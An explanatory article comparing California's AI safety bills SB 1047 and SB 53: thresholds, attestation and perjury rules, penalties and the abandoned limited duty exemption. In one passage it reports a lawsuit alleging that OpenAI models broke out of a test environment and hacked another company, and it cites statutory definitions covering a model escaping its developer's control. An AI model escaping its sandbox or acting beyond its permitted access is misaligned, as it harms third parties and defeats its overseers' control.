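# From safety certifications to published safety frameworks in California's frontier AI bills

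## The two bills and what separates them

The California Legislature has twice passed a bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in September 2024. He signed the second, Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. In November 2026 he was elected to succeed Nancy Pelosi in the US House of Representatives (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026).

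The bills address much the same dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or carries out a large cyberattack on its own, but they differ in what a developer must do about them. SB 1047 would have held developers to a legal standard of care and required attestations, which are formal statements to the state that something is true. Early drafts would have required a developer to attest that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities in a model, while the final text would have required it to attest that it had met the bill's duties. SB 53 has neither a standard of care nor attestations of this kind. It requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, and the state can penalise a developer that departs from its plan.

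### Which models, and how much harm

For the purposes of both bills, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The final text of the first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also put duties on the operators of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its peak rate, would take between eleven and twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

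The count of operations is a proxy for how capable a model will be, which is harder to measure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, explains that progress in AI has come mostly from scaling, or putting more resources into training, so the most advanced models at any moment are generally the ones that took the most computing to train. A developer can also estimate the count before training starts, and an outsider has a better chance of checking it than of checking a claim about capabilities. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to consider early predictability and outside verification, among other factors, when it reviews the definition each year.

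Still, the computing threshold is a proxy, and it can quickly become outdated. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a projection that some models would use roughly 100 times as much computing by 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030, so a threshold set at the frontier in 2024 would soon fall behind it. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the threshold by regulation, while SB 53 only lets the Department of Technology recommend a change to the legislature.

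Each bill combines the count with a dollar threshold. In later versions of SB 1047, a model was a "covered model" only if the computing used to train it also cost more than $100 million. SB 53 bases its threshold on the company's revenue instead. All developers of frontier models have some duties under the bill, but the heaviest fall on "large frontier developers," which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The legislature's stated aim was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

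Both bills also needed a threshold of harm, to separate disasters from the everyday troubles of software. In SB 1047 the term was critical harm. It covered:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a human did it;
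- other grave harms of comparable severity.

SB 1047 put no number on "mass casualties". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The July 2025 draft set the human figure at 100. The incident must also involve expert-level help from the model with one of the same four kinds of weapon, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. SB 53 has no catch-all for comparable harms.

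The two terms also apply to different duties. "Critical harm" defined what a developer had to take care to prevent, while "catastrophic risk" mostly defines what a developer has to write about and report.

### What each bill required

The version of SB 1047 that went to the governor set requirements that started before training. The developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, be able to shut it down completely, and have a written safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General, and the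 developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill also created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have had to approve the state's regulations.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must regularly send that office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The law protects certain employees who report dangers and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

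SB 53 prescribes no particular standard for the plan, according to the Assembly committee's analysis of the draft bill. A developer chooses its own approach and must explain it. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the provisions of the earlier bill that the legislature dropped: the shutdown capability, the duties before training, the annual outside audits, the 72-hour deadline and penalties that rose with the cost of training.

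### How the bills moved through the legislature

The dates up to the signing of SB 53 come from two action lists on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and *Artificial intelligence models*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 20 March to 16 May 2024 | The Senate amends it five times, then passes it on 21 May, 32 to 1 |
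| 5 June, 20 June and 3 July 2024 | The Assembly amends it |
| 19 and 22 August 2024 | The Assembly makes the last amendments |
| 28 and 29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes it, 48 to 16; the Senate accepts the changes, 30 to 9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes an early version, 37 to 0 |
| 8 and 17 July 2025 | Amendments in the Assembly turn it into a bill about published safety plans |
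| 2 and 5 September 2025 | The Assembly rewrites it again |
| 12 and 13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes it, 59 to 7; the Senate accepts the changes, 29 to 8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

The Senate voted unanimously for SB 53 in May 2025, before the bill included a duty to publish a safety plan. At that point it dealt with a public computing cluster and whistleblowers. The July amendments added the duty, and eight senators voted against the finished bill in September.

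Newsom said he vetoed the 2024 bill because it was not based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. Exactly a year later, he presented its successor, SB 53, as the nation's first frontier AI safety law (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Most California bills take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, unless they include an urgency clause or set their own date (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). SB 53 does neither, so its effective date is 1 January 2026.

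California is still working out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

### Three ways to write a safety law

Suppose a state worries about fairground rides. It can make the operator vouch for a result by signing a declaration that the big wheel is safe, and hold him responsible if the declaration is false. It can hold him to a standard of conduct by requiring the care a reasonable operator would take, and a court decides after an accident whether he took it. Or it can make him post his maintenance schedule at the gate and fine him when he skips an inspection on it.

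Having to vouch for a model's safety makes the signer more careful and gives the state a named person to question. But it can also force the signer to claim more than they know. This is a problem with AI models because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it, and a clean test result does not prove that the model is safe.

Under a standard of conduct, an operator who takes proper care has not broken the law, even if something fails anyway. California already applies this idea to accidents in general. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 cites the Civil Code's rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. But a word like "reasonable" gets much of its meaning from custom and earlier cases, and frontier AI has had little time to build up either.

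With a published plan, a court decides the narrower question of whether the company did what its own document commits it to do. The weakness is that the company writes the plan and can commit to very little. Similarly, a fairground operator allowed to set its own inspection schedule would comply with the law by scheduling one inspection a year and carrying it out.

SB 1047 combined all three approaches. Its final text included the signed statement and the duty of reasonable care, and it also required a developer to publish its protocol, with redactions, and to implement it as written. SB 53 still binds a developer to its published plan but drops the duty of care. In judging whether a developer had met that duty under SB 1047, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol and whether it was worse than those of comparable developers. SB 53 mentions "due care" in its opening legislative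 findings, but none of its operative sections requires it.

### Two constitutional objections

Each approach is open to challenge under the US Constitution, and two doctrines matter most here.

Compelled speech is speech that the government forces a person or company to make. For example, a law requiring every baker to hang a sign calling white bread unhealthy would compel speech. The First Amendment protects the freedom to speak, and it also limits the government's power to compel speech.

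A law is unconstitutionally vague if it is so unclear that people cannot tell what it forbids, or that officials can enforce it as they please. Under a park rule against "annoying behaviour", for example, a guitarist cannot tell whether he may play, and the warden can fine anyone he dislikes.

A duty to attest and a duty to publish are both open to the compelled-speech objection, because both make a company write things it might prefer not to. Moving from SB 1047 to SB 53 does not obviously avoid this objection, because SB 53 relies more heavily on compulsory writing. The vagueness objection applies more naturally to standards of conduct, with terms such as "reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk", and SB 53 removes much of the basis for it.

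### Civil penalties and the Attorney General

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a lawbreaker to pay to the state. Unlike a criminal fine, it results from a civil lawsuit, so it carries no risk of prison. Both bills make California's Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, the enforcer. SB 53 explicitly allows only him to sue for the penalty, so a member of the public who thinks a developer has ignored its framework can complain to him but cannot seek the penalty in court.

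SB 1047 allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. Its maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for a later one. Those limits come to about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, and $100 million and $300 million for a model with $1 billion of training compute. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. A single violation can therefore cost a large frontier developer at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and most of them far less.

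SB 1047's percentage penalties would have applied only to violations that caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance. Under SB 53, a developer can owe a penalty for departing from its own framework even if doing so causes no harm and poses no imminent threat.

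The Attorney General can also use older laws, which SB 53 leaves in force. On 16 November 2026, Bonta's office sued OpenAI over a July attack in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state could have brought those claims even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 as well.

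## Certifying that a model is not dangerous: SB 1047's exemption and its removal

Under early versions of SB 1047, a developer that could rule out dangerous abilities in a model could certify this to the state and be exempt from most of the bill's duties for that model. This finding was first called a positive safety determination. Amendments in April 2024 renamed it the limited duty exemption, and an Assembly committee removed it in June.

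The argument was about models that nobody had built yet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, quotes Wiener's estimate that the largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold.

### The March version, step by step

The exemption depended on the term "hazardous capability". The 20 March version defined this as an ability that could be used to cause a critical harm that would be much harder to cause without a covered model. The list of harms was close to the final bill's, but the entries for cyberattacks and for crimes by a model acting on its own covered only damage of at least $500 million, not mass casualties. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data)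 to bring the ability out.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, wanted the $500 million damage threshold removed because a developer running preliminary tests could hardly tell whether an attack would do that much damage or somewhat less.

Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and allow for changes that it or others might later make to the model, such as more training, access to new tools, the removal of safeguards, or combination with other software.

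The bill as introduced in February, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also let a developer reach a positive determination by comparison. The new model qualified if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than a model that already had a positive determination. This option was probably of little use at the frontier, where companies usually train a new model to beat the last one. Developers also had to forecast every relevant score before training, though Wiener himself, in defending the computing threshold, said that average performance rises predictably with computing power but performance on individual tasks less so.

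The bill required a developer that reached a positive determination to certify it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a new office in the state's Department of Technology, and to explain the basis for it. The bill gave the Division no power to approve or reject the certification, so the exemption took effect without the Division's approval.

Before training, a developer that could not determine that its model qualified for the exemption had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. The final bill would require these steps of every covered developer. The developer also had to give the Division a copy of the protocol and follow all "covered guidance", which included federal and state guidance, industry best practice and outside standards. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could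 use a hazardous capability to cause critical harm.

After training the model, the developer had to test it under the protocol and reassess whether it could exclude hazardous capabilities. If so, the developer had to send the Division a certification with its methods and results, within 90 days and no later than 30 days after putting the model into wide use. If not, the developer had to install reasonable safeguards before release and file a certification of compliance every year. The developer could not release the model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

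### When the certificate was wrong

The February text had no rule for a developer that certified a model in good faith but was mistaken. Under the March version, such a developer still counted as complying if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the duties it had skipped. Because the 30 days ran from the end of training rather than from the discovery of the error, the rule would not have protected a developer that found a dangerous ability in the third month after training.

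The protection did not cover an unreasonable determination, meaning one that was wrong because the developer had overlooked reasonably foreseeable risks or foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A problem counted as foreseeable if the developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the Division, or a standards or testing body cited by either agency had identified it by the time the model was released. A developer that certified before training was therefore also responsible for problems that these organizations identified between certification and release.

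It was unclear how the two rules fit together, and the Senate Judiciary Committee presented both without reconciling them. By mid-April, a sentence added to the bill had resolved the tension by providing that a developer's determination did not count as unreasonable if the developer reported a good-faith error on time.

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model called Larch, using 2 × 10^26 operations and $150 million of computing. It has removed most of the biology from the training data, hoping to make Larch harmless. It cannot use the comparison route, because it expects Larch to outperform every smaller model on the market. Its engineers also cannot reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, because an outside biologist could fine-tune Larch on the missing papers and nobody knows how well it would learn from them. The company concludes that it cannot certify Larch, so it takes on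 the duties and trains the model. It then pays biologists to try fine-tuning Larch on those papers, and they get nothing useful out of it. The company files its certification with the results, and after that it no longer has to maintain the release safeguards or make the annual filing.

Suppose instead that the chief executive had certified Larch before training, relying on the filtered data. Two weeks after training ends, a tester finds that a fine-tuned copy gives real help with a pathogen. The good-faith rule covers the company if it reports this at once and switches Larch off until the missing protections are in place. The rule would not cover the company if the tester found the problem in week six. If another company had published the same weakness before Larch's release, a late report would leave Larch's developer with an unreasonable determination and in breach of all the duties it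 had skipped.

### The catch-22 dispute

An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill required developers to certify a model before training it. The coalition argued that developers could not certify a model without testing it, or test it without first training it in a controlled environment. It said this would put developers in a "perpetual catch-22" and prevent them from ever training a frontier model.

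The Senate Judiciary Committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill. Before training, a developer only had to "determine whether it can make a positive safety determination", and it could comply by concluding that it could not make one. The committee thought most developers would reach that conclusion, then adopt the protections and the protocol and go ahead with training.

The committee was right about the wording. The February text already put the duty in these terms, and it set out at length what a developer without a positive determination had to do before training, which would have been pointless if such a developer could not train. The bill could still have stopped a training run, but only because of an unreasonable risk, not because the developer lacked a certificate. However, the committee's answer makes the first step seem rather empty. If most developers could not certify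 before training, they would have had to work through all the covered guidance only to establish that they did not know whether the model was dangerous.

This answer did not address CalChamber's other complaint. In its report on the hearing, CalChamber objected that developers had to certify under penalty of perjury even though the required certainty was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". This objection applies after training as well as before, because a model can pass its tests and still be dangerous.

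This objection seems overstated as a warning about prosecution. The bill required a developer to exclude hazardous capabilities "reasonably", which is less than certainty, and perjury means swearing to something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake would not qualify. The objection is stronger as a doubt about whether the exemption would have worked. A cautious executive might refuse to sign for a model that was almost certainly harmless, while a more confident executive might sign for a riskier one.

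The committee sent the bill on by 9 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024).

### From "shall" to "may"

On 16 April, two weeks after the hearing, the Senate amended the wording that had caused the dispute. It changed "shall" to "may" in the provision on determining before training whether a model qualifies for the exemption. A developer that did not want the exemption could now skip that determination and comply with the duties.

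The old name, "positive safety determination," sounds like a promise that a model is safe, whereas the new one, "limited duty exemption," only describes what the developer gets. The wording of the test did not change. A developer that wanted the exemption still had to swear that it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities.

| | February 2024 | 16 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
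| Name | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption | Limited duty exemption |
| Assessment before training | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |
| What the developer must be able to do | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Provide reasonable assurance that there is none |
| Comparison with another model | Lower scores on all relevant benchmarks | Lower scores, and no greater general capability | Lower scores, and equal or lesser general capability |
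| Certification after training | No mention of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury |

Some of the spring changes made the exemption harder to claim. The comparison route gained a condition about general capability, so a powerful model could no longer qualify just because it did badly on the chosen benchmarks. The certification after training also had to be made under penalty of perjury. The Senate Judiciary Committee had suggested this change to match the certification before training, which already carried that penalty.

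Other changes helped developers. The coalition had complained that nobody could tell which "industry best practices" or standards bodies the bill's covered guidance included, and the committee agreed that the language was arguably too vague. The April text dropped the standards bodies, along with practices recognised only by academic or nonprofit experts, and limited the remaining guidance to what was relevant to models that might have hazardous capabilities.

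By 5 June the test had changed from reasonably excluding a hazardous capability to providing "reasonable assurance" that the model had none. The bill already used the "reasonable assurance" standard for the safety protocol.

### Why the Assembly committee abolished it

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the bill on 18 June, and its analysis gave two reasons for removing the exemption. The first was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. The committee called this confusing and quoted an updated letter from the Chamber of Commerce, which described the catch-22 again in almost the same words.

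An Assembly committee accepted the argument after the bill's wording had changed from "shall" to "may", which weakened the argument. A Senate committee had rejected it under the earlier wording. Two months after the assessment became optional, the Chamber still wrote that the bill "requires" developers to make the determination before training. The argument also applied to only half of the exemption, because under the June text a developer could still wait until there was a trained model to test and claim the exemption then.

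The committee also reasoned that SB 1047 was based on the assumption that models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power are inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

One could reply that computing power is only a proxy for danger, and that exempting large models that turn out to be harmless is one way to correct the proxy's mistakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in the same analysis that models of 10^26 operations might prove "completely harmless". Its remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division change the computing threshold by regulation from 2027. A regulator would then exempt a whole class of models at once, instead of each company judging its own model. But a harmless model above the threshold would be subject to the full duties until the regulator acted.

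The committee thought that the certificate came too early and exempted too many models. It did not argue that the state lacked the constitutional power to make a company certify that its model was safe.

The same amendments dropped the term "hazardous capability" and focused the bill on the risk that a model would cause or enable critical harm. The old definition had excluded harms that would be about as easy to cause without a covered model. The committee pointed out that the bill therefore might not apply if a robot went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The amended text excluded only harms from information that was already publicly accessible.

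### What the June version required

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next printed version of the bill to 20 June. With the exemption gone, developers no longer had reason to swear that a model was not dangerous. The bill's duties now applied to more models, and every developer of a covered model had to carry them out and certify, still under penalty of perjury, that it had done so.

The amendments loosened some duties and tightened others. The committee replaced the ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk with a duty to take other reasonable measures against such risks. Developers now had to "consider" outside guidance instead of implementing all of it. The rules on release, however, became stricter. The earlier text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the committee worried that this only obliged them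 to try their best. The new text said that a developer "shall not" release one. From 2028, a developer would also need a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before release.

Before training, the company behind Larch would do much the same work under the June version of the bill as under the March version. It would secure the model, build the shutdown capability and write the protocol. Larch's $150 million in computing is also well above the $100 million minimum that had been added to the bill by June. Under the March version, the biologists' failure to get anything useful out of Larch would have released the company from most of the remaining requirements. Under the June version, the company would consider those results when assessing whether Larch could cause critical harm. The results may well mean that modest safeguards are reasonable, but the company would still have to install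 them, file a sworn certification within 30 days of release, and file another every year for as long as Larch stays on the market.

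## The annual compliance filing: from sworn certification to signed statement

Besides the exemption, which was a claim about a model, SB 1047 required a claim about the company. Once a year, a senior officer had to certify to the state that the developer had met the bill's duties. The legislature removed the exemption but kept this annual filing in the bill it sent to the governor, after changing the filing's name, its recipient and the penalty for lying in it.

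### What the officer signed

The February text required only developers without a positive safety determination to submit to the Frontier Model Division an annual certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The certificate for a positive safety determination had to be made under penalty of perjury, but the annual certification did not. By 16 April the Senate had extended the perjury requirement to the annual certification.

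The April text required the officer to describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might reasonably have, and to report the results of the capability tests. The officer also had to assess the risk that following the safety protocol would not prevent harm, and to supply anything else the Division considered useful.

Once the June amendments removed the exemption, the bill required every developer of a covered model to file. From 2028, developers would also have had to include a certificate from an accredited outside auditor. The 3 July text replaced that certificate with the auditor's latest report. By then the bill had also dropped the Division's open-ended request for information, and instead required the officer to explain how they had checked that the company complied.

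| | 16 April 2024 | 3 July 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Certification of compliance | Certification of compliance | Statement of compliance |
| Who files | Developers without the exemption | All developers of covered models | All developers of covered models |
| Recipient | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| When | Yearly, on a date the Division sets | Within 30 days of release, then yearly | Within 30 days of release or first real use, then yearly |
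| Under penalty of perjury | Yes | Yes | No |
| Account of how the officer checked | No | Yes | Yes |

The final text required the officer to assess the nature and magnitude of the critical harms that the model, or versions derived from it, might reasonably cause or materially enable, and to give the outcome of the developer's own assessment before release. The officer also had to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms. Finally, the officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed, the testing or other evaluation that supported the statement, and contact details for any third parties they relied on.

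For Larch, the invented model from the previous section, the first part might explain that someone could try to restore the missing biology knowledge by fine-tuning, and that hired biologists had tried this and got nothing useful. The second part might admit that a better-funded team could succeed. In the third, the officer might list the biologists' report, the log of a shutdown drill and the telephone number of an outside laboratory.

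The second part is what keeps this filing from being a safety certificate. An officer could truthfully report that the company had complied with the law and also that its safety plan might fail. (Whether a state can compel a company to write such a thing is a First Amendment question for a later section.)

Under the final text, the first filing could also be due earlier. The July version set the deadline at 30 days after the developer made the model available for commercial or public use. The final version also required the filing 30 days after the developer first used the model for anything beyond training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. A company that used a new model to write its own software, but never released the model, would therefore have had to file at least once. The developer had to file again each year only while the model was in commercial or public use, or available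 for it.

### Could an honest mistake be perjury?

Signing a document under penalty of perjury has the same effect as swearing to it. To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that the person willfully stated as true something they knew was false, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). The maximum sentence is four years in prison, as Chamber of Progress, an industry group opposed to the bill, pointed out in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*.

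In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng explained why the certification frightened developers. It had to analyse the harms a model might reasonably cause, and even leading researchers were unsure what those were. He asked how a team of developers was supposed to work this out and then declare it under penalty of perjury. He also worried that an aggressive prosecutor might persuade a jury years later that safeguards that had seemed reasonable at the time were not.

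Others went further. The startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how someone would misuse their software. Chamber of Progress quoted an example from Dean Ball, then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, in which a hacker who writes poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball suggested the chatbot's developer might face a perjury investigation, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

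Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and that neither are wrong predictions about a model or harms that it causes. He was right under the law as Brookings describes it. Ball's developer didn't know what the email was for, so it is hard to see what the developer could have knowingly lied about. If a rival team later got a pathogen recipe from Larch, the officer's report that the biologists had failed would still be true. The officer would risk a perjury charge only if the biologists had succeeded and the officer had sworn that they hadn't.

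Ng's worry about juries is reasonable, but it concerns a different kind of case. If a jury found Larch's safeguards unreasonable in hindsight, that would establish that the company broke one of its duties, which could lead to a civil penalty, but not that the officer knew this when signing. Ng partly conceded this by suggesting that developers could take expert advice to show that they had no intent to lie.

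Some opponents also confused the two attestations. Chamber of Progress claimed that anyone developing a covered model had to affirm that it "does not have a hazardous capability". That wording comes from the limited duty exemption in the 5 June text, which developers could choose not to claim. Brookings, which was defending the bill on this point, made a smaller mistake by describing the safety protocols as sworn documents. The July text required developers to swear to the certification but only to provide a copy of the protocol.

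The officer was still swearing partly to a judgement, because compliance included having "reasonable" safeguards and not releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. Suppose Larch's chief technology officer had privately written to a colleague that the safeguards were weak, then certified that the company complied. A prosecutor might argue that the certification was a knowing lie, while the officer would say the message expressed ordinary doubt. The spring versions protected good-faith errors about the exemption but had no matching clause for the annual filing, so the officer would have had to rely on the definition of perjury for a defence.

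Brookings reports that some people feared an ambitious prosecutor would exploit the provision. It also notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win a conviction, because intent is hard to prove. The threat, it says, mostly serves to impress on people that they must tell the truth. The fear had some basis, since an investigation can be ruinous even without a conviction, but it was very different from the claim that developers would go to prison for guessing wrong.

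Like SB 1047, California's SB 420 would have required a certification and expanded the crime of perjury. It would have barred state agencies from buying a high-risk automated decision system unless the supplier certified that the system did not violate civil rights laws.

### The August amendments

On 15 August 2024, Wiener announced amendments that removed the penalty of perjury. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which changed the standard of compliance the officer was vouching for. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported the next day that some people thought the changes weakened the bill while improving its chances in the Assembly.

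According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amendments replaced certifications of compliance with statements of compliance, which went to the Attorney General because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors.

Wiener said that the amendments addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Brookings thought that some of those concerns rested on misreadings of the bill, and that the legislature had changed it to accommodate them anyway. That seems fair in the case of perjury. The legislature could have kept the oath and added a sentence protecting honest mistakes, as it had done for the exemption. SB 53 later took a similar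 approach by exempting a developer's statements from its ban on false statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

### The office that would have read the filings

The bill had made the Frontier Model Division responsible for reviewing the annual certifications and publishing a summary of its findings, advising the Attorney General on possible violations, publishing anonymised incident reports and issuing safety guidance. The division could charge developers fees to cover its costs, including a fee for filing a certification, but could spend the money only if the legislature appropriated it.

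In June, the Assembly privacy committee gave the Division the power to accredit outside auditors and change the computing thresholds. Because the committee recognised that the Division would now help decide whom the law covered and how strictly it applied, it moved the Division to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat each for industry, academia and the open-source community, and two for appointees of the legislature's leaders.

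Ng thought a small, unelected board would be an easy target for lobbyists and could pull small teams into the law by changing the threshold for fine-tuning. The committee had stressed that the Division could not change the $100 million minimum, but that minimum protected developers who trained a model from scratch. The July text set no minimum cost for those who fine-tuned someone else's model, so Ng had found a real gap. The August amendments closed it with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning that no agency could change.

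Calvin attributed the decision to abolish the Division to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The Government Operations Agency took over the Division's work on thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors. The Board remained and grew to nine members.

But the final text did not expressly require anyone to review the annual filings or publish a summary of them. The filings would usefully go straight to the Attorney General, who could sue. However, the Attorney General's lawyers might struggle to judge the quality of a company's account of its biological testing, and the bill no longer provided a specialist office to advise them.

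The public lost the Division's summaries. However, the final text exempted safety protocols and audit reports from California's public records law, but not the statements of compliance. A journalist could have requested a statement, although the law's general exceptions might have blocked the request.

### Lying to the Attorney General

Even without the oath, a developer that lied in its statement would still have broken the law. Calvin said the statements would come under existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. Brookings described the replacement as California's standard civil liability for lying in such documents. Neither identifies the statute. Calvin claimed that the bill created no *new* criminal liability, which does not rule out criminal liability under existing law.

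The final text preserved that liability by stating that it did not limit other laws. It also prohibited false or materially misleading statements about a developer's safety protocol, but this added little because it covered only statements that already violated another state law.

The final text had no penalty specifically for a false statement of compliance, although Campus Technology reported that the bill now imposed only civil penalties for false statements to authorities. The bill's percentage penalties applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat, a limit that Anthropic had requested. If Larch's developer had lied about its testing and no harm or imminent threat had resulted, the Attorney General would have needed some other law to seek a penalty.

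The bill's August amendments allowed the Attorney General to seek civil penalties from an auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in an audit report, whether or not any harm followed. Oddly, the company being audited faced no specific penalty for lying.

### What a named signatory adds

In a large company, the people who run the tests, write the safety plan and deal with regulators may hardly know one another. If the company as a whole reports that it has complied, each of them can assume that someone else checked. Requiring a senior officer to sign the report gives that officer a reason to find out whether anyone did.

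Suppose Larch's developer had built a shutdown system but never tested it. Before signing, the chief technology officer asks for a record of the test and learns that there isn't one. The officer can delay the filing until the engineers run the test, whereas a junior compliance manager might not have the authority to delay it. This benefit comes before any lawsuit and doesn't depend on the Attorney General reading the statement.

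The required account of how the officer verified compliance made it harder to sign without checking. An officer who had read only a two-page summary would have to say so or lie. If something later went wrong, investigators would start with a list of documents and people to contact. An employee who knew the company had skipped a test would also have a specific claim to dispute, and the bill protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General.

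The penalty of perjury would have given the person signing a greater personal stake, because a company can pay a fine but its chief technology officer would have to serve the prison sentence. Brookings suggested that removing the penalty might make little difference because convictions are so rare. This may underestimate how carefully executives read a document that could send them to prison, even if that outcome is unlikely.

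The threat of perjury charges could also have made the filings less useful. A worried officer would probably let lawyers draft the assessments, and the lawyers would prefer sentences too vague to prove false. Without that worry, the officer might be more willing to write plainly that the biologists had only two weeks and that a longer attempt could succeed.

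## From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

In August 2024, "reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance" as SB 1047's standard, shifting the focus from evidence of safety to the developer's conduct. A driver who has her brakes serviced on schedule has taken care, but whether she can be confident that they will work depends on what the garage can detect. Neither standard required a developer to rule out all risk, because both applied only to "unreasonable" risk, a term the bill never defined.

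### What reasonable assurance required

The June text, printed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), used "reasonable assurance" in two places. Following the protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. The protocol also had to identify, before training began, "specific tests and test results" sufficient to provide reasonable assurance about the model and versions derived from it.

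The bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", but it did not specify how much confidence developers needed. A developer that was 95 percent confident in its model could not tell from the definition whether it had complied.

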